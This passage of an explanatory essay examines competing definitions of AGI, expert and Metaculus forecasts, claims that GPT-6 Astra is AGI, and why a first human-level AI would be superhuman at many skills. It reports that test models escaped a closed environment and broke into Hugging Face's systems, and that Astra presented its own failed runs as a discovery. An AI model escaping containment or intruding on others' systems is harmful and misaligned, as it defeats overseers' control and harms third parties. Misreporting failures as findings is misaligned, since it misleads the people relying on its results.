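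Without such a signal, a model has to notice its own mistakes, and Hong and colleagues describe a serious failure to do so. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

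Mollick found the same weakness when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The facts were right, but the first version was joyless and the next looked like a game for small children. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. With his feedback, it did in a short time what he thought would have taken people months. This suggests that the models often lacked the judgment to see what needed fixing more than the skill to fix it.

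Clear feedback doesn't guarantee success, though. Players of the video game Slay the Spire always find out whether they have won. Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the top human players win an estimated 85%.

Graders also disagree more about open-ended work, as they did on GDPval. Some of the apparent gap in ability may come from differences in taste or unclear instructions from the client. Mollick wasn't always sure which of these he was seeing.

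### Changing jobs, customers' preferences and physical work

The most serious problem with testing AI on jobs is that jobs change. In 1800, most Americans worked on farms. Machines have since taken over most of what those workers did, but people moved into other work, and those machines were nowhere near human-level AI. This can also happen within a job. If software takes over 80% of a receptionist's tasks, employers will redefine the job around the other 20%, and the software will again be unable to do what receptionists do.

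An evaluator can avoid this by using a fixed list, such as all paid work in 2026. The list will gradually become outdated, but the score will still show progress. If the list keeps changing, AI could improve every year without its score rising. Neither Nilsson's test nor OpenAI's charter specifies a year.

Another objection is that what people will pay for isn't a good measure of ability. AI Impacts notes that even a microscope might be "super-human" by that measure. METR mentions definitions of AGI that require $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. A company could earn the profits by doing one thing very well, and laws or cautious managers could prevent the growth by keeping a very capable system out of most workplaces.

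Counting the workers that machines replace can also underrate what the machines can do. If the law requires a human doctor's signature, for example, people will keep that job however good the machines become. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that economic definitions can't give a verdict on AGI without evidence that AI is replacing workers. That is true of definitions based on economic effects, but Nilsson asked what machines *can* do. An evaluator can test that with a blind comparison of machine and human work, before any employer decides whether to use the machines.

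The tests described here leave out a large part of human work because they all use tasks done on a computer. METR's own definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, although it requires expert-level performance on complex projects that last for months. Mollick limits his definition to intellectual tasks on a computer and admits that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

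Leaving out physical work is reasonable for someone who wants to know when AI could take over research or programming, but a test without it isn't enough to show that AI can do what people do for a living. A system that completed all 240 freelance projects might still be unable to clean a hotel room or hand tiles to a roofer, and both jobs are on Nilsson's list.

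## How the definition changes forecast dates and claims of arrival

In the fall of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task that people do, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two groups' forecasts were 69 years apart.

### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

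*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of both questions. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." "Full automation of labor" arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

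AI Impacts had asked much the same questions in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, when 352 researchers took part. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

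The order makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought that "occupations" included physical work and "tasks" didn't, or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people how much each one involves. The most common answers to that request were jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents'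 own field.

Even the same definition produced different dates when the question format changed. Half the respondents saw a list of years and gave a probability for each, and they put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away. The other half saw a list of probabilities and gave a year for each, and they put a 50% chance 17 years away.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, the researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a longstanding mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI put forward a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. OpenAI says an internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it.

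*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a more specific definition. Machines reach human level when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, a US database of occupations. This wording specifies the reference group, the share of tasks, the task list and the year, but it doesn't require a general system. Because the machines only have to do the tasks "collectively", a thousand narrow programs could qualify.

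### A panel's forecast of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. AGI, for this survey, is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025.
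- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

News reports can easily drop the condition "if AGI comes this century", which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and the chance that it comes by 2050 is 50% under that condition, then the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' upper estimate was a 75% chance by 2065 under the same condition, or 60% overall. Drawing a straight line between the two overall chances puts an even chance of AGI at about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

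The panel's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in three ways, because it doesn't need to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost more than a person. It is harder in one way, because it has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Yet the 2026 experts gave a slightly later date than the 2023 researchers, despite two and a half years of rapid progress. Forecast dates therefore also depend on who answers and on what the question asks them to assume, not only on how it defines the target.

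Both groups may be underestimating the pace of progress. The panel's experts and superforecasters were asked to predict the longest software task, as measured by METR, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answers were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a good reason to expect short-range milestones sooner than the panel does, but they are weaker evidence about 2050, because the last few occupations could take a long time to automate.

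### Metaculus's checklists

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lists specific tests for AGI rather than asking people to judge whether a system is "general". It has one question for a weak version of AGI and another for a stronger one.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has four requirements: passing a fairly easy Turing test, working out what pronouns refer to, scoring well on the SAT college entrance exam, and playing a 1984 Atari game skillfully. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick shared a list in March that credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the game. But the question requires one system to meet all four requirements, so three models that each passed one test wouldn't be enough.

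The strong question also asks for a single system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces its criteria:

- **Conversation:** The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it.
- **Robotics:** Given a suitable body and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car.
- **Knowledge:** It averages at least 90% on a large set of questions from many subjects.
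- **Programming:** It passes a demanding test of writing code.

In 2026, while both questions were still open, Metaculus gave median dates of September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for strong AGI. These forecasts may predate Astra. A year earlier, the dates were October 2027 and June 2033, so the strong date had moved earlier by more than two and a half years and the weak one by six weeks. The weak date may have moved less because AI companies have little to gain from proving that a model can play a 42-year-old game, so the question could stay open long after a system could meet its criteria.

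A third Metaculus question asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear. The median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for strong AGI. The comparison is rough, because the questions have different forecasters and adding medians is only approximate. But the order is possible, since a machine could be superintelligent by most definitions before anyone had connected it to a robot that could build a model car.

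Checklists make it easier to agree on whether a system has passed, but passing may not show what people wanted to know. The car task is meant to test general skill with physical objects, but a robot trained only for that task could pass without having that skill.

### What Brockman and Huang announced

Information Age quotes Brockman as saying that AGI's creation would probably turn out to be "about this time, and I think it might be about this model." Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived." Neither gave a checklist or a definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently described AGI as a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

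Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. Few AI researchers would accept this definition.

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research organization, checked the model against a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and much of the evidence was uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

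Some of the AGI Society's evidence wasn't about Astra. The Society relied on results from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain. It also pointed out that a different OpenAI model had found the Navier–Stokes proof. Even if several systems each have part of what AGI requires, no single one of them is necessarily AGI.

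The next table applies some of the definitions discussed so far to the version of Astra released in September.

| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can do things outside its direct training | Language models could already do this in 2023 | Yes |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Almost perfect on short games with one harness; most other skills untested | Not shown |
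| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Mixed scores on professional tasks; no test covers the whole economy | Not shown |
| *A Definition of AGI*: full marks in ten mental abilities | No public set of scores | Not tested |
| Turing's imitation game | Results come from earlier GPT models | Not tested directly |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Met only 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for its own staff | Almost certainly not |
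| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | The same result, and no general ability to do physical work | No |

It is much easier to show that a system fails a definition that uses "every" than one that uses "most". Astra fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test if it is clearly worse than a professional in even one occupation. Showing that it fails the definition in OpenAI's charter would require measuring its performance across the economy, which nobody has done. Brockman's claim is therefore hard to refute under his own company's definition, and just as hard to confirm.

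Johnson concludes that Astra isn't AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by, but without a definition, nobody can say that Astra *isn't* AGI either. Her stronger, more specific complaint is that a high score shows that a system does well on a particular test, and inferring general intelligence from that requires a further argument. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI has arrived confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

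Others think Astra has passed. Forrester, a consulting firm that had published its own criteria in 2025, titled its verdict *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But Forrester agrees with the critics about Huang, and thought his post sounded more like marketing than measurement because he never defined AGI.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, answered Huang by pointing to a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

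Six of the tasks are things many capable people can do or learn: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without making things up, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing a large program without bugs. A seventh is turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. The other three are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

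When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, a remark quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums. Astra's results suggest that it was at least close to succeeding at two. It learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games very efficiently, and it formalized the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither result shows that it succeeded, because those games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and the mathematical task requires formalizing arbitrary proofs, not just one.

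A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's bet objected that the three prizewinning tasks verge on superintelligence, and Forrester says much the same. The arithmetic supports them, because the pass mark is eight and only seven tasks are outside that group. An AI therefore has to match prizewinning writers or scientists at something to pass, and hardly any human could do so. That is a reasonable standard for a bet partly about matching "leading humans", as Marcus and Brundage put it, but it is far above what a typical adult can do. Failing it would be little evidence that a system isn't human-level in the ordinary sense.

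### Rules for judging a claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a way to judge definitions before applying them to any system. It assumes that the purpose is to reach a public verdict, and rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. **A usable test.** Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed, and could a system fail?
2. **Generality.** Does the definition require a wide range of abilities, with the range fixed in advance, or require the system to cope with situations it wasn't prepared for?
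3. **Autonomy.** Does it say whether the system has to set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
4. **A standard of comparison.** Which people, or what other standard, does the system have to match?
5. **Stability.** Does the pass mark stay the same once results are known, with a record of any changes?

The paper doesn't add up the ratings because a total would hide a definition's weaknesses. It also includes questions about who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who can change the rules. The answers don't affect the five ratings, since a company may have a financial interest in a claim that is true. They help a government or a customer decide whether to rely on that company's definition.

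The paper tests this on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. These definitions did poorly on generality, autonomy and the standard of comparison, because whoever makes the claim can choose favorable tasks and favorable people to compare AI with.

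The September announcements are hard to judge by these criteria because they included no test, range of abilities or comparison group. The people making them also had something to gain. Brockman's company built the model, and Huang wrote that it had been trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Fortune reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts too, because Marcus helped develop *A Definition of AGI* and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks. The dates partly support Marcus, since the bet on those tasks came before that definition. But someone who uses two definitions should say which one an AI would have to meet to change his mind.

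The criteria need more testing. One person chose the definitions, rated them and ran the trial, so others might rate them differently. According to the paper, people with other purposes would also need different criteria. A safety regulator, for example, might prefer a definition that sometimes triggers a warning too early.

### Whether to keep the threshold at all

Some researchers would rather stop asking when AGI arrives. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI would not suddenly transform the economy at any particular level of ability, because companies first have to build useful products, and then people and institutions have to change how they work, which can take decades. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test, whose success was obvious to observers. An announcement that AGI has arrived gives businesses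 and governments much less to act on than that test did.

This is a strong argument about economic effects, but some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. Fried reports that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened before Astra's release and didn't depend on whether the models counted as AGI.

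That incident fits a different argument for dropping the threshold, that it directs attention to the wrong abilities. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post, points out that an AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous. The phrase encourages people to dismiss a system because it can't invent a salsa recipe, or because the best human players still beat it. It may also make them think the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious.

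Machines can also reach the same result with a different mix of skills. Early champion chess computers probably had worse intuition than grandmasters, but they won by examining far more moves. An AI system doing AI research might likewise have poor taste in ideas and make up for it by testing thousands of them. Someone worried about AI speeding up its own development should therefore watch for that directly rather than wait for AI to match people at everything. AI Impacts similarly warns that, under its own definition, predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any system is technically human-level.

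The reasons for keeping the threshold are mostly practical. One reader who replied to the forum post defends "human-level" as a way to discuss hypothetical systems that are neither clearly below people nor clearly above them, but admits that such systems may never exist. Forecasters also need to ask the same question repeatedly to see whether opinion is changing. HLMI may be a poor description of what matters, but its wording stayed the same, so the surveys could show that researchers' expected date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. And some contracts give companies different rights once AGI exists, so the signatories need a yes-or-no definition.

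The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a region whose borders matter only once you are near. Someone driving to the Alps from several hundred miles away doesn't need to know exactly where the mountains begin. "Human-level AI" was clear enough for planning research when every system was far below people at most things. Astra meets some definitions and fails others, so the exact definition now matters. The old terms are still clear enough for general conversation about where AI is heading, but anyone writing a contract, law or forecast needs to specify the test.

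## Why the first human-level system would be superhuman at many things

GPT-6 Astra is excellent at extremely hard mathematics but can't do the work of Epoch AI's staff. By the time a later system can do the staff's work, it will probably be even further ahead of people in mathematics. If AI keeps improving this unevenly, the first system to match people at everything will be far better than people at most things.

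### The argument

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, made this argument in her notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) also makes it, under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman". Grace stated the first premise below and the conclusion. The other two premises are needed to connect them.

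1. A machine is human-level only if it is at least as good as a person at every relevant skill.
2. Machines reach human level at different skills at different times.
3. Machines keep improving at a skill after they reach human level.

When a machine matches people at the last skill, it will have been better than them at most others for some time. Grace wrote that such a machine might seem "very super-human" rather than "human-level".

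The first human-level system will almost certainly be superhuman at some things. Calculators and chess programs already beat people, as Bostrom points out in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, so any general AI that can run them will be superhuman at arithmetic and chess from the start. We don't know how many other skills it will be superhuman at, or by how much.

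AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, expects AI to be "vastly superhuman at some important tasks" before it reaches human level at every one. *From AGI to ASI* sets a lower standard for AGI, which is matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. It still expects the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. This would be wrong only if future systems lost abilities that today's systems have.

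This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A reader in Grace's group asked why AI progress couldn't be made to stop at human level, and suggested building the first AGIs with their code fixed in their chips and no wireless connection. Those limits might keep a machine from improving itself, but if the argument is right, the machine would already be superhuman at many skills when it was built.

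### A simple model of the gap

Some invented numbers can illustrate how far ahead the other skills might be when the last one reaches human level. Suppose human-level AI requires 100 skills, and the dates when machines reach human level at each one follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. About two-thirds of the skills would then reach human level within five years of the average date. If the dates are independent, the last skill should reach it about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 years, after the average date.

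By then, machines would have had 12.5 years to improve beyond human level at a typical skill, and about 25 years at the first skill to reach that level. The table also shows the results if the dates are correlated or if only 90 of the 100 skills are required.

| Version of the model | Time from the average date until AI is human-level | Skills that passed human level at least five years earlier |
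|---|---|---|
| All 100 skills, independent dates | 12.5 years | about 92 |
| All 100 skills, dates correlated at 0.75 | 6.3 years | about 68 |
| Any 90 skills, independent dates | 6.2 years | about 60 |
| Any 90 skills, dates correlated at 0.75 | 3.1 years | about 23 |

The dates would be correlated if they had a common cause, such as cheaper computing, which might bring every skill forward. With a correlation of 0.75, three-quarters of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is common to all the skills and moves their dates together. Only the remaining quarter separates them, and the square root of a quarter is a half, so the gap halves.

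Dropping the ten slowest skills also halves the wait, because a few late skills cause much of the delay. If the skills' arrival dates are independent, the last skill arrives almost two years after the one before it. A definition that requires "most" skills therefore allows a much smaller lead than one that requires "every" skill.

The results also depend on how finely we divide human ability. With the same five-year spread, the last of 10 broad skills would arrive 7.7 years after the average, and the last of 1,000 narrow skills 16.2 years after it. The arrival dates also may not follow a bell curve. If a few skills, such as those needed for physical work, are unusually hard for machines, the wait could be much longer than any of these figures.

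### Far above people: mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence that AI is already far ahead of people at something difficult. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been unsolved since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

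The proof is about 17 million lines long. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and several independent programs confirmed that the proof was valid. Two other tools confirmed that it proved the right statement.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that two classes of algebraic problems, known as VP and VNP, are different. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this since 1979. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also describes a 16-year-old who solved several open problems in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

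People still contributed a lot to some of these results. VentureBeat points out that they choose the problems, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results. Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly, for about six weeks according to VentureBeat. The Riemann proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but is weaker evidence of what the AI could have done alone.

OpenAI's less famous results may be better evidence of that. In October, the company released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* article summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). No mathematician could produce hundreds of new results that way.

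AI's abilities are uneven even within mathematics. Claude was extraordinarily good at helping to find Alpöge's proof, but the result was much too long for anyone to learn from directly. Alpöge released it without a readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Luke Sernau and his collaborators have since produced a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original length. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson still expects it to take years to extract the ideas.

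### Still unreliable: questions that are easy for people

Four days after Alpöge released the proof, a team at Google published a test of questions that most people can answer easily. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had several tries and needed only one correct answer, they scored 100%. But when they had to answer every question in a group correctly on every try, they averaged 85.8%.

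The best models can therefore answer these questions, but they aren't fully reliable. A model that is right 97% of the time has about an 89% chance of being right four times in a row, if the tries are independent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

The test makes models look somewhat worse than ordinary easy questions would. Each group began with a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also kept only questions that would seem absurd for such a capable system to get wrong. A score of 96% to 98% on questions chosen this way suggests that the remaining weaknesses are fairly small. People also make careless mistakes, so 85.8% may not be far below what a person would score under the same rule.

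Other weaknesses are more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models do worse in languages less common in their training data, and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Their poor judgment in open-ended work, which Epoch AI and Mollick noticed, probably matters more to an employer than an occasional error in counting objects.

### Measuring an uneven profile

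Researchers often call this pattern "jagged". The word comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants, described in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, a z-score, shows how far the model is above or below the human average on a scale that is the same for every task. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. It is zero if the model has the same z-score on every task.

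Their example uses AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students that is scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of grid puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

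Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor at both tasks, and less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to show a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to show how the method works. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) says that systematic research on jaggedness is at an early stage.

Here too, the result depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from students who are very good at mathematics. Compared with typical adults, both models would have a much higher z-score in mathematics, and their profiles would look more jagged.

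The index could also make the first human-level system look much smoother than it is. To stop extreme results from dominating, Morris and colleagues suggest a limit, such as counting any z-score above 3 as 3. With that limit, a system that was vastly superhuman at 99 tasks and exactly average at one more would have a jaggedness index of only 0.30, about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

For this reason, the full list of scores is more useful than the index. Morris and colleagues also recommend tracking a system's "floor", meaning its general level of ability, separately from the "spikes" that rise above it. They think the floor determines how close a system is to AGI, but the spikes could transform parts of society before the floor reaches AGI.

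### If "human-level" means competitive overall

The premise that a human-level machine must match people at every skill is a matter of definition, and some people might prefer a weaker one. AI Impacts considers calling a machine human-level if it is "competitive with a human" overall, with some superhuman talents and some missing skills, but rejects this definition as hard to make meaningful. If machines were judged by price, even a microscope would qualify, and a machine could be worth as much as a person without agency, superior mental abilities or any tendency to put people out of work and shape the future.

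This is a good objection to using price, but there are other ways to define "competitive". An evaluator could average a system's results on a long list of mental tasks, and a microscope would fail nearly all of them. Whoever chose the list would still have to decide how much each task counts, but that is also true of other definitions of AGI.

The conclusion also holds under the weaker definition. A machine that equals people overall but is worse at some things has to be better at others. Suppose that in the model with independent dates, a machine counts as competitive once it has reached human level at half the skills. That would happen around the average date, 12.5 years before the machine reaches human level at the last skill. By then, about 16 skills would have been at or above human level for at least five years.

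A machine could match people overall without beating them at anything only if it had the same balance of abilities as a person. No current AI is close to that. Which of the two definitions we use therefore affects how many of a system's skills are superhuman when it first counts as human-level, and whether it still has serious weaknesses.

### If general learning raises every skill together

The argument would be much weaker if machines reached human level at every skill at about the same time. That could happen if all their skills depended on one general ability to learn. Krakauer found that a single score captured most of the variation between models on several benchmarks, which is some evidence for a common cause.

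But the common cause would have to be extremely strong to close the gap. In the model, a correlation of 0.9 still leaves about four years between the average skill and the last one, and 0.99 leaves about 15 months.

A machine's skills can also improve at the same rate but reach human level at different times, because people are much better at some skills than at others. Human vision is excellent, while human arithmetic is slow and full of mistakes. A machine that improved equally fast at both would overtake people at arithmetic long before it overtook them at vision. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed a version of this in the 1980s. According to Morris and colleagues, he found that high-level reasoning took little computing power compared with perception.

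Two theoretical papers suggest that larger models won't necessarily have more even abilities. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, making a system larger raises its average quality without removing the unevenness. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues that a system's profile of abilities depends on where its training has the most effect, which depends on its goals, its data and how its skills are connected. The paper calls for tests on real training runs. Until someone does them, the two papers show only that unevenness can persist as systems grow.

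*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that a few missing abilities may cause many of current models' weaknesses. One is metacognition, or managing one's own thinking, which people use to make up for other weaknesses. For example, a student who procrastinates and gets a D on a midterm may start studying harder. If models lack a few such abilities, one breakthrough could fix many weaknesses at once.

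That would bring human-level AI sooner and leave less time for the other skills to get further ahead, but it wouldn't undo the lead that AI already has in mathematics. Morris and colleagues expect AI to stay jagged, but they raise the possibility that a sufficiently advanced AGI might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at. That wouldn't undo the lead either. The system's weak skills would catch up with its strong ones, so it could end up superhuman at nearly everything.

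Developers might also get a system with more even abilities by combining models with different strengths, as *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* proposes for scientific ideas. A system that always used the best model for each skill would have fewer weaknesses but would keep all of those models' superhuman skills.

### If progress stops near human level

Large language models first learn from text that people wrote, so their skills might level off near those writers' ability. For example, there is no obvious reason why a system that only imitates legal writing would become better than the lawyers it learned from.

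Even a system that only imitates people could surpass any individual, because its training data includes work by experts in every field, and no person is an expert in all of them. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that an AI at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but not above it in any of them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

Models can also learn by means other than imitation. When a computer can check the answers, developers can train a model on its own attempts and reward the ones that work. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training on data that AI systems generate themselves, in simulations and the real world, may also help overcome a shortage of good human data. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that models can go beyond human data in mathematics, because there was no human proof for Claude to copy, though Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks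 the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

A plateau is more plausible for skills whose results a computer can't easily check, such as writing a good novel or choosing a worthwhile research question. If people have to judge the results, training may stop helping once they can no longer tell which of two answers is better. *From AGI to ASI* considers it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. It expects progress to depend more on the limits of computing power and on diminishing returns. That judgment is about AI as a whole, so particular skills may still stall.

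Some skills also have a natural limit. If the task is to count the mugs without steam and there are four, the best possible answer is four, and most people get it right. A machine can count mugs faster or more reliably than a person, but it can't give a better answer. Many of the basic tasks that AI still gets wrong are like this, so the last skills to reach human level may be ones with little room to go beyond it.

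If some skills level off at human level, the first human-level system will be superhuman at fewer things, but it will still be ahead of humans in mathematics and any other skill that didn't level off. If even one required skill levels off just below human level, AI will never be human-level under the strict definition, however good it gets at everything else.

The argument also has a gap that depends on whom "human-level" refers to. A system that has passed the typical adult at a skill isn't yet superhuman at it, because the best people may still be far ahead. If "human-level" refers to typical adults, the first human-level system will be superhuman only at the skills where machines have had time to advance from the typical adult's level past the best person's. In the model with independent dates, they have an average of 12.5 years. If "human-level" means matching the best person at every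 skill, any further progress makes a system superhuman.

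## How wide the human range is and how fast machines cross it

When a machine first matches the typical adult at a skill, the best people may still be far ahead of it. How soon it overtakes them depends on how wide the human range is and how fast machines are improving. In most of the skills researchers have checked, machines took decades to cross the whole range, although two recent cases took only two to four years. Some well-known writers on AI have expected machines to cross it almost at once.

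### A short distance on a long scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the human range is narrow. In everyday life, he says, people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continues far to the right. He places the village idiot and Einstein very close together because their brains have the same parts and the genetic differences between them may be minor. When he showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

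Bostrom turned Yudkowsky's picture of how much minds differ into a prediction about speed. In the talk excerpted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he imagined it taking many years of hard work to build an AI as smart as a mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. "And, a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," he said, referring to a celebrated physicist.

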